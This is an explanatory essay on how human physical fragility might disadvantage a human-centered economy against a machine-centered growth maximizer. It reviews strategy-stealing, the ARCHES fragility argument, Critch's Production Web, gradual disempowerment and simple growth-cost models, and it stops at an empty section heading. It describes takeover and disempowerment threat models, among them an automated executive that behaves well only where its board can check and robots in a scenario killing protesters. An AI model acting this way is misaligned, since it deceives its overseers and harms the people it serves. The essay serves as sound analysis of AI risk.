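# Human physical fragility in competition between human-centered and machine-centered economies

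## Why human bodies could be a disadvantage in economic competition

People can live only in a narrow range of physical, chemical and biological conditions. They need air with enough oxygen and little poison, temperatures at which sweat still cools them, clean water, a steady supply of food and some protection from disease. Machines can do without most of these. Writers on AI risk call people's dependence on these conditions human fragility, and they worry about it partly for economic reasons. If AI systems and robots come to do most of the world's work, an owner who doesn't care what happens to people could save money by letting the conditions for human life deteriorate, and might outgrow owners who pay to maintain them.

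Suppose that two companies, H and G, each own half of the world's AI systems and robots. The systems are equally capable and all have intent alignment, meaning that each tries to do what its owner wants. H wants people to stay alive and well, so it fits filters to its smelters, keeps farmland for growing food and stockpiles vaccines. G is a growth maximizer, so it spends everything on gaining more resources and nothing on keeping people alive. Does H lose ground even though every AI is obedient, and if so, how fast?

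H runs a human-centered economy, whose owners want people alive and well and bear the costs of that. G runs a machine-centered economy, which machines operate for machines and which would keep growing with no people left alive. In *My theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), the AI researcher Andrew Critch makes nearly the same distinction between a "human economy" and a "machine economy", and argues that making AI obedient does nothing about owners who are indifferent to human survival. He estimates a 50% chance that humanity dies out through a gradual handover to machines, in addition to a 35% chance of extinction from losing control of an early human-level AI. He expects 1 to 10% of people to go along with the handover willingly, which is close to the share of AI developers who would accept human extinction, according to his impression from talking to hundreds of colleagues.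 These are one person's forecasts, and they don't include an estimate of what keeping people alive would cost H.

### The strategy-stealing assumption

There is good reason to expect a human-centered economy to hold its own against a machine-centered one, because it can copy whatever the machine-centered economy does. Paul Christiano's *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019) gave this idea its usual form. Suppose that people control 99% of the world's resources and unaligned AI, meaning AI that pursues goals of its own, controls 1%. One might hope that people would end up with about 99% of the influence over the long-run future. To reach that conclusion, Christiano had to assume that whatever an unaligned AI can do to gain long-run influence, a similarly sized group of humans can do with similar success. "Stealing" here means copying. The influence is flexible, meaning resources and power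 whose use people can decide later. The human-centered economy can therefore acquire land and build factories now, just as the machine-centered economy does, without first settling what they are for.

The mathematics behind this comes from Jessica Taylor's *Strategies for coalitions in unit-sum games*. In Taylor's game, every player picks an action and receives a share of a fixed total. The game is symmetric, meaning that if two players swap actions, they also swap shares. Taylor proved that if a coalition contains at least k/(k+1) of the players, for some whole number k, and knows how its opponents play, it can secure an expected share of at least k/(k+1) of the total.

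1. Split the large coalition into k groups, each as big as the opposing side. Any players left over can do what they like.
2. Have each group copy the opponents' strategy independently of the other groups.
3. By symmetry, each of the k groups expects the same share as the opponents. There are now k+1 equal shares or something smaller, so the opponents can't expect more than 1/(k+1).

With k = 99 this is Christiano's example, with 99 human groups each doing as well as the one unaligned AI.

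The guarantee goes up in steps, so a coalition with 60% of the players can count on only half of the total, and a commenter on the post pointed out that no better general guarantee exists. Coalitions with less than half of the players get no useful guarantee. Taylor gave a game in which everyone who picks the most popular action splits the pot, and a majority can take nearly everything by choosing an action at random and moving together. So human-centered owners can take comfort in the theorem only as long as there are a lot of them. Taylor also raised the more practical difficulty that the right way to gather resources depends on where you are and what you already have, and it isn't obvious what copying somebody's strategy means when your situation differs from theirs.

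Human bodies break the symmetry that the proof depends on. If H and G both release a dangerous pathogen, H loses the people it exists to serve, while G loses nothing it values, so the same action has different consequences depending on who takes it. The assumption of a fixed total is also doubtful, because a plague or a war destroys resources instead of moving them from one owner to another. The side that minds the destruction less can use it as a threat.

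Most of Christiano's post lists ways the assumption could fail, and the fourth is "Human fragility". An AI with no need of people could release a plague or wreck the ecosystem with little harm to itself. An agent serving a person can't do the same, because it needs that person alive. Christiano added that machines may instead be the more fragile side. This is plausible, since computing depends on chip factories and power grids that are easy to disrupt. He also described a fallback if the outside world became too dangerous. AI systems could somehow store people and revive them later, competing in the meantime without having to keep the planet habitable. If storage worked, it would cap the resources H needs to protect people, since guarding a vault should take far fewer resources than guarding a biosphere.

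In the comments on Christiano's post, Wei Dai, a frequent critic of his proposals, objected that the word "assumption" sounded like a settled premise when it was closer to a goal for researchers to work toward. Christiano replied that he had meant something one assumes for the sake of argument, and that he would welcome a better name for the goal. On that reading, the post leaves open how large the fragility problem is, and it gives no figure.

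### The Human Fragility Argument

A year later, Critch and Krueger (2020) built a more general argument on the same fact in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*. The argument concerns "prepotent AI", their term for AI whose deployment would change the Earth at least as much as humanity has so far, and which no group of humans could stop or reverse, even if all its members agreed to try.

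1. People need highly specific conditions: oxygen, liquid water, an absence of noxious compounds, tolerable radiation, air pressure and temperature, and complex digestible food.
2. Machines tolerate a far wider range. They already work under the ocean, in space and on Mars, where people can go only with machines to keep them alive.
3. Prepotent AI, by definition, changes the Earth globally and unstoppably.
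4. Many kinds of change, if they compound for long enough, would break at least one of the conditions in the first premise. Any particular path to disaster is unlikely, but there are many paths.
5. Most possible future states of the Earth are therefore ones that people could not survive, and prepotent AI deployed without any effort to make it safe for them would probably bring one about.

ARCHES gives no numbers for the first premise, so those in the table below come from human physiology, US workplace rules, aid agencies' planning figures and World Health Organization (WHO) guidelines. Wet-bulb temperature is the reading on a thermometer wrapped in wet cloth. It combines heat and humidity, and so tracks how well sweat can cool a body.

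| Condition | What people need | What happens outside that range |
|---|---|---|
| Oxygen | About 21% of sea-level air; US workplace rules set a floor of 19.5% | People faint below roughly 10% and die within minutes near 6% |
| Heat and humidity | A wet-bulb temperature below 35 °C in theory, and below about 31 °C in humid-heat tests on healthy young adults | The body can't shed its own heat, and long exposure kills |
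| Drinking water | Roughly 2 to 3 litres a day, more in hot weather | Death within days |
| Food energy | About 2,100 kilocalories a day on average | Death after one to two months without food |
| Fine particles (under 2.5 micrometres across) | A yearly average of at most 5 micrograms per cubic metre, the WHO guideline | No sharp limit; heart and lung disease rise with exposure |

The rows describe different kinds of harm. Too little oxygen kills everyone in a room, while almost everyone alive today breathes more fine dust than the WHO recommends, and most of them reach old age. An owner could cause a great deal of the harm in the bottom row without coming close to causing extinction. That harm still matters for H, because its goal includes people's health as well as their survival.

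The first two premises are hard to dispute, but the step to "most possible states of the Earth" needs care. Counting possible states helps predict the outcome only if the process that selects among them is largely insensitive to human survival, and Critch and Krueger grant this. They compare an arbitrary prepotent AI to an arbitrary planet, which would almost certainly be uninhabitable, but add that the odds depend on how much effort people put into steering AI development. Their conclusion covers only AI deployed "absent any effort to render it safe to humanity". H does make an effort, and the argument doesn't show that this effort would fail, or even that it would require much of H's resources.

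The argument in ARCHES also fits G imperfectly. G starts from a habitable planet and makes whatever changes are profitable, rather than picking a state of the Earth at random. Removing the oxygen from the atmosphere would be a vast project with no obvious return, whereas venting heat and untreated exhaust saves money from the first day. For H, it matters how many of the profitable changes cross a limit in the table, and counting all physically possible Earths can't settle that. ARCHES also describes a world where prepotent AI is already unstoppable. If H has half of the world's AI, G's half is probably not prepotent, since H and its machines could push back.

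The fourth premise does carry over to the competition between H and G. H has to keep every condition within bounds, all the time and wherever people live, and it fails if G's growth pushes even one out of bounds. ARCHES leaves open whether this makes H's job hopeless or just tedious, and cites two bodies of research that point in opposite directions. Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents" predicts that complex, tightly connected systems will eventually fail, while studies of highly reliable organizations have found that well-run hazardous operations can go for decades without a disaster.

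### Side effects, competition and attack

Critch's essay lists pollution, resource depletion and armed conflict as ways a machine-centered economy could kill people. Each would require the human-centered economy to spend its money on different things.

Pollution is a side effect of growth. The smelters in G, the machine-centered economy, produce exhaust, and cleaning it costs money. Critch and Krueger imagine that, ten years from now, half of all humans can suddenly think a thousand times faster. If the industries that sped up most were dirty ones, they could quickly ruin the physical environment without anyone intending it. Critch's Production Web, a scenario in which automated companies drift away from human needs, is similar. H, the human-centered economy, can clean up its own exhaust, but its people will still breathe G's. Unless H can make G stop, it has to pay both to limit its own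 pollution and to shelter its people from G's.

Competition for land and energy could harm people without poisoning them. A person who eats 2,100 kilocalories a day uses about 100 watts, so eight billion people use roughly 0.8 terawatts as food, compared with the 20 or so terawatts that the world economy uses. But growing the food takes up nearly half of the world's habitable land, about 48 million square kilometres including pasture. Solar farms on that land, at an average of 10 watts per square metre, would yield about 480 terawatts, or 24 times what the world uses now. G would therefore have a reason to turn farmland into solar farms. *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) cites a concession by the economics writer Noah Smith, who is otherwise hopeful about human jobs, that if energy can be turned into computing, it could be profitable to starve people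 to make more AI.

In Mohseni's own bargaining model, people lose out this way without any war. Bargaining guarantees each side only what it would get if the talks broke down. Suppose human welfare was 100 before AI, and a breakdown would reduce it by 40%, through fighting or through losing land, energy and materials to a stronger competitor. Any deal above 60 would then be better for people than no deal. They might peacefully accept 70 and be much worse off than before. Where AI is only a tool, Mohseni treats the people who control it as the other party, which is G's position. People fare worst in the model when they have no leverage, meaning nothing the other side needs and no way to do it serious harm. Owning half of the machines gives H plenty of leverage, but people who own none would depend on H to bargain for them.

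Christiano's plague example concerns deliberate attack, where the outcome depends almost entirely on the cost of defense. The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to cancel a given amount of spending on attack or damage. If it takes ten dollars of filters, vaccines and guards to cancel one dollar spent on a pathogen, the balance favors offense, and H could go broke defending people against a much smaller rival.

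Opinions on this balance differ a lot. Byrnes argued in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* (2022) that even powerful, well-behaved AI systems would in many scenarios fail to protect the world from bad ones, partly because attacking is easier than defending. Ethereum co-founder Vitalik Buterin is more optimistic. In *My response to AI 2027* (2025), a reply to a widely read scenario of AI takeover, he reasoned that if the strongest AI can cover forests and fields with factories by 2030, the second strongest can put sensors, lamps and air filters in people's buildings by then. He seems right about what H would be able to build, but he leaves out the cost. H has to equip every building where people live, while an attacker needs only one release to get through.

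A commenter on Critch's essay objected to the idea of a slow economic defeat. The commenter argued that technology advanced enough to run an economy without people would favor offense so heavily that somebody would kill everyone quickly, on purpose or by accident, long before pollution or hunger could. Critch agreed about the next decade, but his forecast runs to 2050, and over that longer period he still expects the slow route to account for more of the risk.

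## The Production Web scenario and the dispute over it

Critch described the slow route to extinction three years before his healthtech essay. *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)* (2021) tells several versions of a story called the Production Web, in which humanity dies out even though no single person, company or AI system is responsible.

1. Software companies sell a "management assistant" that reads a firm's accounts and messages and tells the staff what to do. Managers find that it can do nearly their whole job, including settling conflicts. Firms that don't use it fall behind.
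2. The most automated firms close deals faster than the rest, so they trade more and more with one another. Between them they cover materials, construction, utilities and robot factories that can build almost anything, and this "production web" can keep running with no input from outside. Within a few years most of its human workers have left with generous retirement packages.
3. Banks are too slow for these firms, which switch to digital currencies, and regulators lose the paper trail. Goods are so cheap that nobody can prove in court that consumers have suffered. Even board members can't tell whether their companies are serving people or just keeping them quiet.
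4. People finally realize that the firms' goals are incompatible with human survival. By then the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them for basic needs, so nobody can shut them down.
5. The firms use up or ruin things that people need and machines don't. Critch lists farmland, drinking water and the oxygen in the air.

In other versions the software replaces engineers before managers, or the banks automate too and keep up. Governments then demand detailed reports, but countries with looser rules attract the firms and boom, and the stricter countries have to relax their rules or lose importance. In the fastest version, software agents start building factories that build more factories. Each takes six hours to assemble and produces five more a day. If nothing slowed this down, a one-hectare factory would multiply to cover all the land on Earth in about two weeks.

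Critch calls such a process robust and agent-agnostic, meaning that it tends to end the same way no matter who carries out each step. His example is a group walking to a restaurant. Different people may lead at different times, and some may wander off and rejoin the others, but the group still gets there. Competition has a similar effect in the Production Web. If H, the human-centered company, insists that people review every deal, faster firms take the business. Critch concludes that fixing one AI system or one company may not be enough, and might even be harder than changing the conditions under which they all compete.

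Human fragility enters in the last step, which Critch describes in a single sentence. His three examples, oxygen, drinking water and farmland, aren't equally plausible. Burning a thousand billion tonnes of carbon, roughly the amount in the world's proven reserves of coal, oil and gas, would use up only about 0.2% of the oxygen in the air. Replacing drinking water takes little energy, since desalination uses about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per cubic metre. Supplying eight billion people with three litres a day each would take about 3.5 gigawatts, the output of three or four large nuclear reactors. Farmland is the most plausible example, because solar farms could take its place.

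### Christiano's objection

In the comments on the post, Christiano asked why the owners would let this happen. Shareholders need food and oxygen, so if these were running desperately short, an AI system working for them should put as much effort into securing supplies as it puts into building factories. He also didn't see why a company whose owners want to benefit from it would aim at maximum production. He argued that a company with well-aligned AI would automate just as fully, make the same trades and then use the proceeds as its owners wished, and he asked at which decision such a company goes wrong.

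Critch answered that boards of directors would give up control a little at a time. At first an automated chief executive meets the board regularly to check that it is still doing what the members want. The meetings slow the company down, so the board tells the chief executive to stop asking. It may warn them that it will serve them less well, but they tell it to go ahead because their competitors are doing the same. Every board wishes the others would stop, but they fail to make a deal, and antitrust law makes one harder to reach.

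Christiano thought this machine was plainly misaligned. A machine that behaves well only where its owners can check, and knows its other actions will kill them, isn't trying to do what they want. Critch preferred to treat alignment as a matter of degree, with small shortfalls adding up. He suggested that a system that is 0.9999 aligned may look perfect, but 0.9999 multiplied by itself a million times is almost zero. The dispute is partly about words, but Christiano seems right that an AI with intent alignment would tell its owners they were about to starve, even if they had asked for few meetings. So the 2021 story needs either machines that fall short of intent alignment or owners who hear the warning and can't act on it.

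Carl Shulman, another researcher who joined the discussion, argued that the major governments could act on a warning of catastrophe. The US, its NATO allies and Japan had a combined output of over $40 trillion and China over $14 trillion, in a world economy of over $130 trillion. These governments would be few enough to strike a deal if AI advisers honestly told them that everyone was going to die, including their leaders. They could also sacrifice a lot for safety and still stay ahead of smaller rivals. Shulman acknowledged that this could change if AI let small firms and countries match the great powers in weapons before anyone could stop them.

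Critch and Christiano came closest to agreeing on how much efficiency would be lost by preserving human values. Christiano, citing an estimate by Shulman, thought the loss would be very small even over cosmological time. In his example, the average owner reinvests 99% of their income, while one owner reinvests 95% and spends the rest. Christiano wrote that by the time the economy has grown ten thousandfold, that owner's share of it will have fallen by about half. If anything, this overstates the decline, since the share falls by about 31% if the growth rate of wealth is proportional to the fraction reinvested. Christiano added that taxes usually move far more wealth than this from high savers to low savers, and that war redistributes wealth even faster.

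Critch agreed that supporting people takes very few resources in the long run. He worried about the early years, when several powers are racing and a small advantage could decide who sets the terms. He imagined two cultures, A and B, that both want to preserve human values. Within A, a group comes to care only about efficient business and makes A productive enough to threaten B. B responds by letting a similar group develop within its own culture. No single step alarms the leaders enough to make them negotiate, and eventually the two groups matter more than the cultures they came from.

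Christiano asked why the efficient group would pull ahead, since people who care about human welfare can also invest to gain influence. Critch drew on a suggestion by Wei Dai that groups with a single shared goal coordinate better than groups with mixed goals. Production-minded firms in A and B might therefore cooperate with each other more easily than A and B can. Christiano disagreed, arguing that an American manufacturer that gave its secrets to a Chinese rival would lose business, so competition would eliminate the kind of firm Critch's argument depends on. Critch replied that two monopolies could agree to charge each other less. Any two companies can do that, though, whether or not they care about human welfare.

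By the end, Christiano and Critch agreed that keeping people alive takes few resources in the long run and that obedient AI can still fail to negotiate a good deal for its owner. They also agreed that it would be a bargaining failure if everyone took part in a system that everyone thought was bad. They still disagreed about how likely such a failure is when all the owners have good AI advisers, and about whether indifference to people gives a company much of a head start. Christiano had the stronger case on the head start, because Critch never produced the concrete example Christiano had asked for.

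But neither of them estimated the cost of damage from outside. The owner in Christiano's example decides how much to spend, whereas H's cost of sheltering people from G's pollution depends on how much G produces. That cost could be large even if H's other spending on people were modest.

### Industrial dehumanization

The main gap in the story was Christiano's question about why obedient machines would let their owners starve. In his 2024 essay, Critch answered it by changing what some of the owners want. The boards in the 2021 story wanted to live but failed to bargain for it. In the process he now calls industrial dehumanization, some owners are content to see people die out, so they don't stop the machines. Critch calls their attitude successionism, meaning they accept machines as a successor species and expect human extinction within their own lifetimes.

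Critch placed 28 of his 35 percentage points for loss of control before 2030, with everyone dead by 2040, and 40 of his 50 points for the gradual handover between 2030 and 2040, with the last people dying in the following decade. He counted any case in which runaway AI builds the machine economy as loss of control, so the two figures add up to 85% without overlap. If everyone were dead by 2035, he would expect loss of control to be the cause, since industrial dehumanization takes longer.

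His estimates have changed a lot. In the 2021 discussion he gave at least a 10% chance this century to a race between cultures that ends in extinction, and at most about 3% to a single AI taking over the world. His 2024 forecasts were for slightly different events, but the two sets of figures are so far apart that it is hard to put much weight on either.

Critch's remedy is to keep industries that serve people, such as healthcare, farming, education and entertainment, rich enough to lobby for human survival. One commenter asked how people could keep laws protecting them in force once they had no economic, political or military power. Critch conceded that they couldn't, and said that people must keep some power over the economy to survive. Another commenter pointed out that people who would strongly oppose extinction hold most wealth and political power. This commenter thought the hard part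 was getting them to agree that extinction is coming and on what to do about it, and that AI could help with both. This seems a fair challenge to Critch's 50% estimate, since his successionists would have to outgrow or outmanoeuvre a much larger group.

### Hunger in a rich economy

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) describes how people could go hungry even if no owner wanted that to happen. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of the US economy, and about 60% of the economy's output goes to labour. Farms and shops serve people because they can pay, and most people get their money from work. If AI does the work instead, that income disappears unless something replaces it.

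In the milder outcome, which they call relative disempowerment, people live well on investments or government payments but have less and less influence over the economy. In absolute disempowerment, people struggle to meet basic needs in an economy that looks wealthy. AI systems outcompete them for land, energy and raw materials, so necessities become more expensive even as total output grows. Suppliers then find more profitable customers than people, and the supply chains that keep people alive deteriorate. Products that require more thinking than material could stay cheap, so people might have excellent virtual worlds but too little food.

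Even without pollution, ordinary prices could drive people off the land if they had little to spend. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critical review of the paper, disputes that condition, arguing that people own the machines by default. If AI systems earned their own wages, companies could keep making more of them until those wages barely covered running costs, and governments could tax away over half of anything above that. The likely result is extreme inequality among people, which is bad for most of them but leaves some in charge.

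According to the review, the incentives to produce heavy emissions or stop growing food probably wouldn't be strong enough. It also argues that an agreement shouldn't be too hard to reach, because only a few dozen people lead the most important states and AI companies. At worst, those leaders could wait in a bunker or have their brains scanned while the competition runs its course. A bunker for a few dozen people is affordable, but it wouldn't protect anyone else.

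Even so, the reviewer offers a version of the paper's argument that they found more convincing than expected. People who worry about AI tend to use it less and start fewer AI companies, so they may lose ground. This handicap for H does not depend on the price of food or clean air. H could avoid it by using AI as eagerly as G does, but the people who would run H may find that hard.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) removes the human owners from the story. By 2028 or 2029 in this scenario, people who have befriended humanoid robots are debating whether robots deserve rights, and more and more jurisdictions grant them. In 2030 robots join the workforce as legal persons. They soon do most of the world's producing and consuming and make up most of the electorate. Covering fields with solar panels becomes more profitable than farming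 them in more and more regions. Poisonous pollution, which doesn't bother the machines, rises in some places. Within a few years of the world giving up agriculture, most of the remaining people die from starvation or other side effects.

Critch and Tsimerman classify these deaths as unintentional, although the robots in the story also kill violent protesters "as pests". The scenario shows how farmland could disappear through a series of profitable decisions. But the decisive event comes earlier, when people give machines the right to own property and vote. H loses because the law lets machines own most of the economy and make up most of the electorate, not because keeping people alive is too expensive.

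### Boiling the oceans

In reply to Kulveit and colleagues, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt said he thought that if everyone had a vastly superhuman AI representing their interests, people could keep roughly their initial share of wealth, much as the strategy-stealing assumption predicts. They would also need physical protection against weapons that favour the attacker, such as engineered pathogens. He expected this protection to arrive within a year or two of AI reaching that level, but said there might be huge problems in the meantime.

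Greenblatt then conceded that soon after very powerful AI arrives, industry on Earth will by default boil the oceans with heat from fusion power, and that anyone who stays out of that industry might fall substantially behind. But he didn't think it would be very expensive to protect people through this period, especially if they were willing to become emulated minds running on computers. He also guessed that boiling the oceans, rather than moving industry into space, would speed up growth by much less than a year.

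If he is right about the speed-up, H and G could both agree to spare the oceans and accept a modest delay. But if only H holds back, it loses the time and the oceans boil anyway. How much H has to give up to keep the Earth habitable then depends on whether the two can make and enforce a deal, which is what Critch and Christiano disagreed about. Greenblatt was also optimistic only about human survival, and thought most of the biosphere might be physically destroyed. Somebody who wants to keep a living planet, or who doesn't regard an emulated mind as the same person, would have to give up more than he had in mind.

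Duvenaud, a computer scientist and one of the paper's authors, called this a good objection and replied that everything depends on how hard it is to coordinate. People might be fine if coordination is easy, but if it is hard, they might walk into the trap even though they understand it. In the comments on *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, a post about the paper, he confirmed that the paper's claim covers even fully aligned AI representatives, which might still fail to solve important collective action problems, though he wasn't certain of it. He thinks the main question is whether such problems get easier or harder as everyone gets smarter together. For example, superhuman diplomats might end an arms race between their countries, or they might find new ways to threaten each other.

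Duvenaud also compared people to monkeys in a valuable forest beside a city, with human advocates who sincerely represent them. Companies and the government keep bidding for the land or taxing it. Even the monkeys with index funds eventually have to sell, and then they go broke paying rent. The comparison fits the farmland problem well, but the claim about index funds is doubtful. A fund that tracked the whole economy would also hold shares in the landlords, so those monkeys would go broke only if rents grew faster than the fund, if taxes took too much or if they had too little invested at the start.

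In a 2026 post in *Thomas Larsen's Shortform*, Larsen complained that "gradual disempowerment" lumps several different dangers together. He expects AI systems that are aligned with their owners to compete on the owners' behalf and then hand over whatever surplus is left. In his view, this can go wrong if competition and war consume the whole surplus, if the AI wasn't really working for people, or if hard competition does something fatal early on, such as boiling the oceans before people have taken countermeasures. The last danger is the one that comes from human fragility, and in Larsen's account avoiding it depends on preparing in time. One commenter objected that he was considering only individual owners, and that groups and institutions made up of people don't necessarily want what people want and could gain power at people's expense.

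### Two models from November 2026

Even if supporting people takes few resources, it remains unclear who will choose to support them. In the bargaining model in Mohseni, if AI makes resources s times as productive in human hands, people need only 1/s of all resources to be as well off as they were before AI, or 1% if s is 100. But an AI, or an owner behind it, that needs nothing from people and doesn't care about them will agree to give them that 1% only if it would lose more than 1% of what it could produce with all resources should talks break down. People need less leverage when they need a smaller share, but they still need some. The model also measures people's needs as a share of resources in general, so it leaves out harms such as poisoned air or a climate too hot to live in, which people might not be able to fix with a bigger share.

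*The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) models populations that grow and shrink. In the model, some AI activity helps people, and the rest only helps the AI spread, which harms people. AI systems that share software and hardware can all fail at once. If people mainly restore the systems that have helped them, helpfulness acts as insurance, and natural selection can favour it. But selection can preserve some helpfulness and still leave too little for people to survive.

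In Lo and Zhao's model, whether people die out depends on whether the machines can recover by themselves. If they can't, a shrinking human population leaves the machines more exposed to failures, so their numbers fall and they do less harm, which under the model's assumptions keeps some people alive. If they can, the human decline can continue until nobody is left. G's machine-centered economy belongs to the second case by definition, as does the Production Web once it runs without outside input. However, Lo and Zhao assume that self-serving AI activity harms people, and they don't estimate how much damage a given amount of industry does or what it would cost to prevent.

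## How the cost of keeping people alive affects shares of a growing economy

How far H, the human-centered company, falls behind G, the growth maximizer, depends mostly on how the cost of keeping people alive grows, and much less on how large it is today. A fixed annual cost soon becomes trivial for a growing company, but a cost that rises with the company's income never does.

Suppose that companies H and G start with equal wealth, W₀, which earns a return r. G reinvests everything, so it has W₀e^(rt) after t years. H has an extra cost, and H's relative size is its wealth divided by G's. The examples below mostly use r = 30%, compounded continuously, so that wealth grows by 35% a year and doubles every 2.3 years. No large economy has ever sustained such growth, but forecasts for an economy run by AI come close. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a survey of the dangers of AI, reports an estimate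 by Barnett of 25% a year or more.

### A fixed bill, a share of income and a delay

If H spends F dollars a year on filters, food and vaccines, its wealth changes by rW − F each year, and so

W(t) = (W₀ − F/r)e^(rt) + F/r.

After a while the last term hardly matters, and H looks like a company that started with F/r less money and had no costs. This is because F/r is the endowment whose returns would cover H's costs forever, so H could set that sum aside on the first day and reinvest everything else.

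Suppose H has $200 trillion and spends $1,000 a year on each of eight billion people, or $8 trillion a year. At a 30% return, the endowment needed to cover this is about $27 trillion, so H ends up permanently 13% smaller than G. At a 4% return, the endowment would be $200 trillion, which is all H has, so H would never grow. Fast growth therefore makes a fixed cost easier to bear, provided H's income covers the bill at the start. If the bill grows at a rate g below r, the one-time loss becomes F/(r − g). With r = 30% and g = 20%, H would need to set aside $80 trillion and would end up 40% smaller than G.

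If the cost is instead proportional, so that H spends a constant fraction s of its income and reinvests the rest, H grows at the rate (1 − s)r and its size relative to G shrinks as e^(−srt). With s = 2%, H is about 6% smaller than G after ten years and 45% smaller after a hundred. In the exchange with Critch, Christiano describes an owner with this kind of cost, who reinvests 95% of their income. Lo and Zhao apply the same principle to populations subject to random shocks, where the type with the higher average growth rate eventually outnumbers the other by any given factor.

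A small cost can take a very long time to matter, though. If G has grown M-fold, H's relative size is M^(−s), so at a 2% cost G has to double fifty times before H falls to half its relative size. A century at r = 30% would multiply G's wealth by about ten trillion. If energy use rose in proportion from today's 20 terawatts, it would exceed half of the Sun's entire output. Growth would probably run into physical limits before a 2% cost did H serious harm. A 20% cost, however, would halve H's relative size in five doublings, which would take less than twelve years at the same growth rate.

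H may also lose time instead of money, for example by testing a new kind of factory for leaks before building it. If H starts τ years late and then grows as fast as G, its size relative to G stays at e^(−rτ). At r = 30%, a one-year delay leaves H 26% smaller than G. If wealth doubles every year, the same delay leaves H with half of what G has, and if wealth doubles every month, H has less than a four-thousandth. Greenblatt expected a short delay from sparing the oceans, but how much H would lose from it depends on the doubling time, which nobody knows yet. If H alone waited three months, it would lose 16% with yearly doubling and seven eighths with monthly doubling.

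### Paying for somebody else's pollution

H's people also breathe G's exhaust. Suppose cleaning it up costs a fraction c of G's output, and H pays for all of it. If G is k times as large as H, the cleanup takes a fraction ck of H's income. With c = 2%, this is 2% when the two economies are equal in size, 18% when G is nine times as large, and all of H's income when G is fifty times as large. Cleaning up H's own exhaust would add two percentage points.

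The burden also grows over time, because paying it makes H smaller relative to G. H's wealth changes by rH − crG each year while G's grows by rG, so the ratio H/G falls by cr every year. With c = 2% and r = 30%, that is 0.006 a year. The table compares this with the other costs, assuming H and G start out equal.

| Cost to H, at r = 30% | H's size relative to G after 10 years | After 100 years |
|---|---|---|
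| Fixed bill, 2% of H's income in the first year | 98% | 98% |
| 2% of H's income every year | 94% | 55% |
| 2% of G's output every year | 94% | 40% |
| One-year delay at the start | 74% | 74% |

If H starts out the same size as G, it could pay for G's pollution for about 167 years. If H starts out one ninth as large, it would go broke in eighteen and a half years, during which G doubles only eight times. So the human-centered side can probably afford to clean up a growth maximizer's pollution if it starts with at least half of the economy, but probably can't if it starts with a tenth.

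The smaller H's own accounts would show little sign of trouble at first. Its wealth would grow seventeenfold over the first fifteen years. Around then, G would become fifty times as large as H, and the cleanup bill would exceed H's income. H would run out of money about three years later. Kulveit and colleagues warn that rapid growth and apparent prosperity could hide a shift in economic power, as they would in this simple case.

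The calculation assumes that H keeps cleaning up whatever the cost. It could instead move its people indoors, behind filters, and let the outside air deteriorate. In Lo and Zhao's equation for human population growth, the influence of AI on people rises with the number of AI systems per person, and may either level off or keep rising. The cost of protection from air pollution probably levels off, since a well-sealed building costs about the same to run in thick smoke as in somewhat thinner smoke. Once everyone is indoors, H has a fixed bill again, which it can afford if it moves them before spending its wealth on cleaning up.

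If the law makes polluters pay, H stops falling behind G. Each company then spends 2% of its output on the damage it causes, so both grow at 98% of the rate r and the ratio between them stays constant. Partial payment helps proportionally, so if G covers half the cost of its pollution, H falls behind half as fast.

Without such a law, H can still try to pay G to pollute less. Suppose a filter on G's smelter costs $1 million, while sheltering H's people from the same smoke would cost $10 million. H would save money by buying the filter, but G can charge up to $10 million to allow it, and anything G receives above the filter's $1 million cost goes into more growth. G would also have a reason to build dirtier smelters so that it could sell H the right to clean them.

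*The Future of Human Evolution* (Bostrom, 2004) addresses a related problem. It warns that digital minds devoted only to growth could crowd out the minds whose lives people value, and it suggests taxing the former and subsidizing the latter. It argues that only a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making power at the top, could sustain this policy, because a smaller power that taxed its most productive industries would fall behind those that didn't. The same worry applies to charging a growth maximizer for pollution if it can move its smelters to a country that doesn't charge.

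Bostrom also pointed out that people tend to underpay for things that benefit everyone. Each person who wants the valued kinds of mind to survive can leave the expense to the others. Clean air has the same problem. So far we have treated H as a single company, but the human-centered side would consist of many owners, each of whom would breathe the same air whether they contributed or not.

### Costs that can wait

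Carl Shulman argued in 2012 that caring about welfare does not have to slow a civilization's expansion much. He imagined two neighbouring civilizations that begin colonizing an otherwise empty universe at about the same time. The Eudaimonians want to fill it with happy lives, while the Locusts only want to spread as fast as possible. Both send out probes that land, build more probes and send those further on. The Eudaimonians can expand exactly as the Locusts do until they reach the most distant galaxies, and only then start spending on welfare.

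Until that point, the only extra thing the Eudaimonians carry is the instructions for what to do at the end. Shulman suggested that these might need about a billionth more data storage and slow a probe by a trillionth. The Eudaimonians would then fall a hundredth of a light-year behind the Locusts over ten billion light-years, a delay of less than four days at close to the speed of light.

Shulman's argument covers the proportional cost, with s at around a trillionth instead of 2%. Even that would be enough to lose nearly everything in an endless race. He answered that the race does end, because the expansion of the universe leaves only galaxies within a few billion light-years in reach. He also assumed that error-checking would keep the Eudaimonians' goals from changing on the way, and that they would burn resources for extra speed whenever this gained them more than it used up. A commenter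 objected that the plan takes a lot of foresight and self-control. Shulman replied that it is easier to program self-control into a probe than to find it in a person.

This argument applies poorly to human bodies because it depends on delaying spending, and the spending that keeps people alive can't be delayed. H has to feed and shelter people throughout the race, may lose time at the start, and has to cope with G's exhaust. Shulman's figures don't account for any of this. They would become relevant if H could store people or scan their brains and revive them later, as Christiano suggested.

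In the talk *Can goodness compete?*, Joe Carlsmith (2025) described how locusts could win even when the spending can wait. They might burn up an entire galaxy to reach the next one 1% faster. Anyone who wanted to use that galaxy for something couldn't do the same without giving up what they were racing for. If their rival wanted to turn galaxies into paperclips, the two sides could agree to stop burning them. Locusts would refuse because they have no other use for galaxies. Carlsmith also listed the need to protect frail human bodies among the possible disadvantages of good values.

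G is close to a locust but should be a little easier to deal with. Because it aims to gain resources, it would install a filter for anyone who paid more than the filter cost. It would refuse only deals that left it with fewer resources for growth, which might well include an agreement to spare the oceans.

### Competing for land and energy

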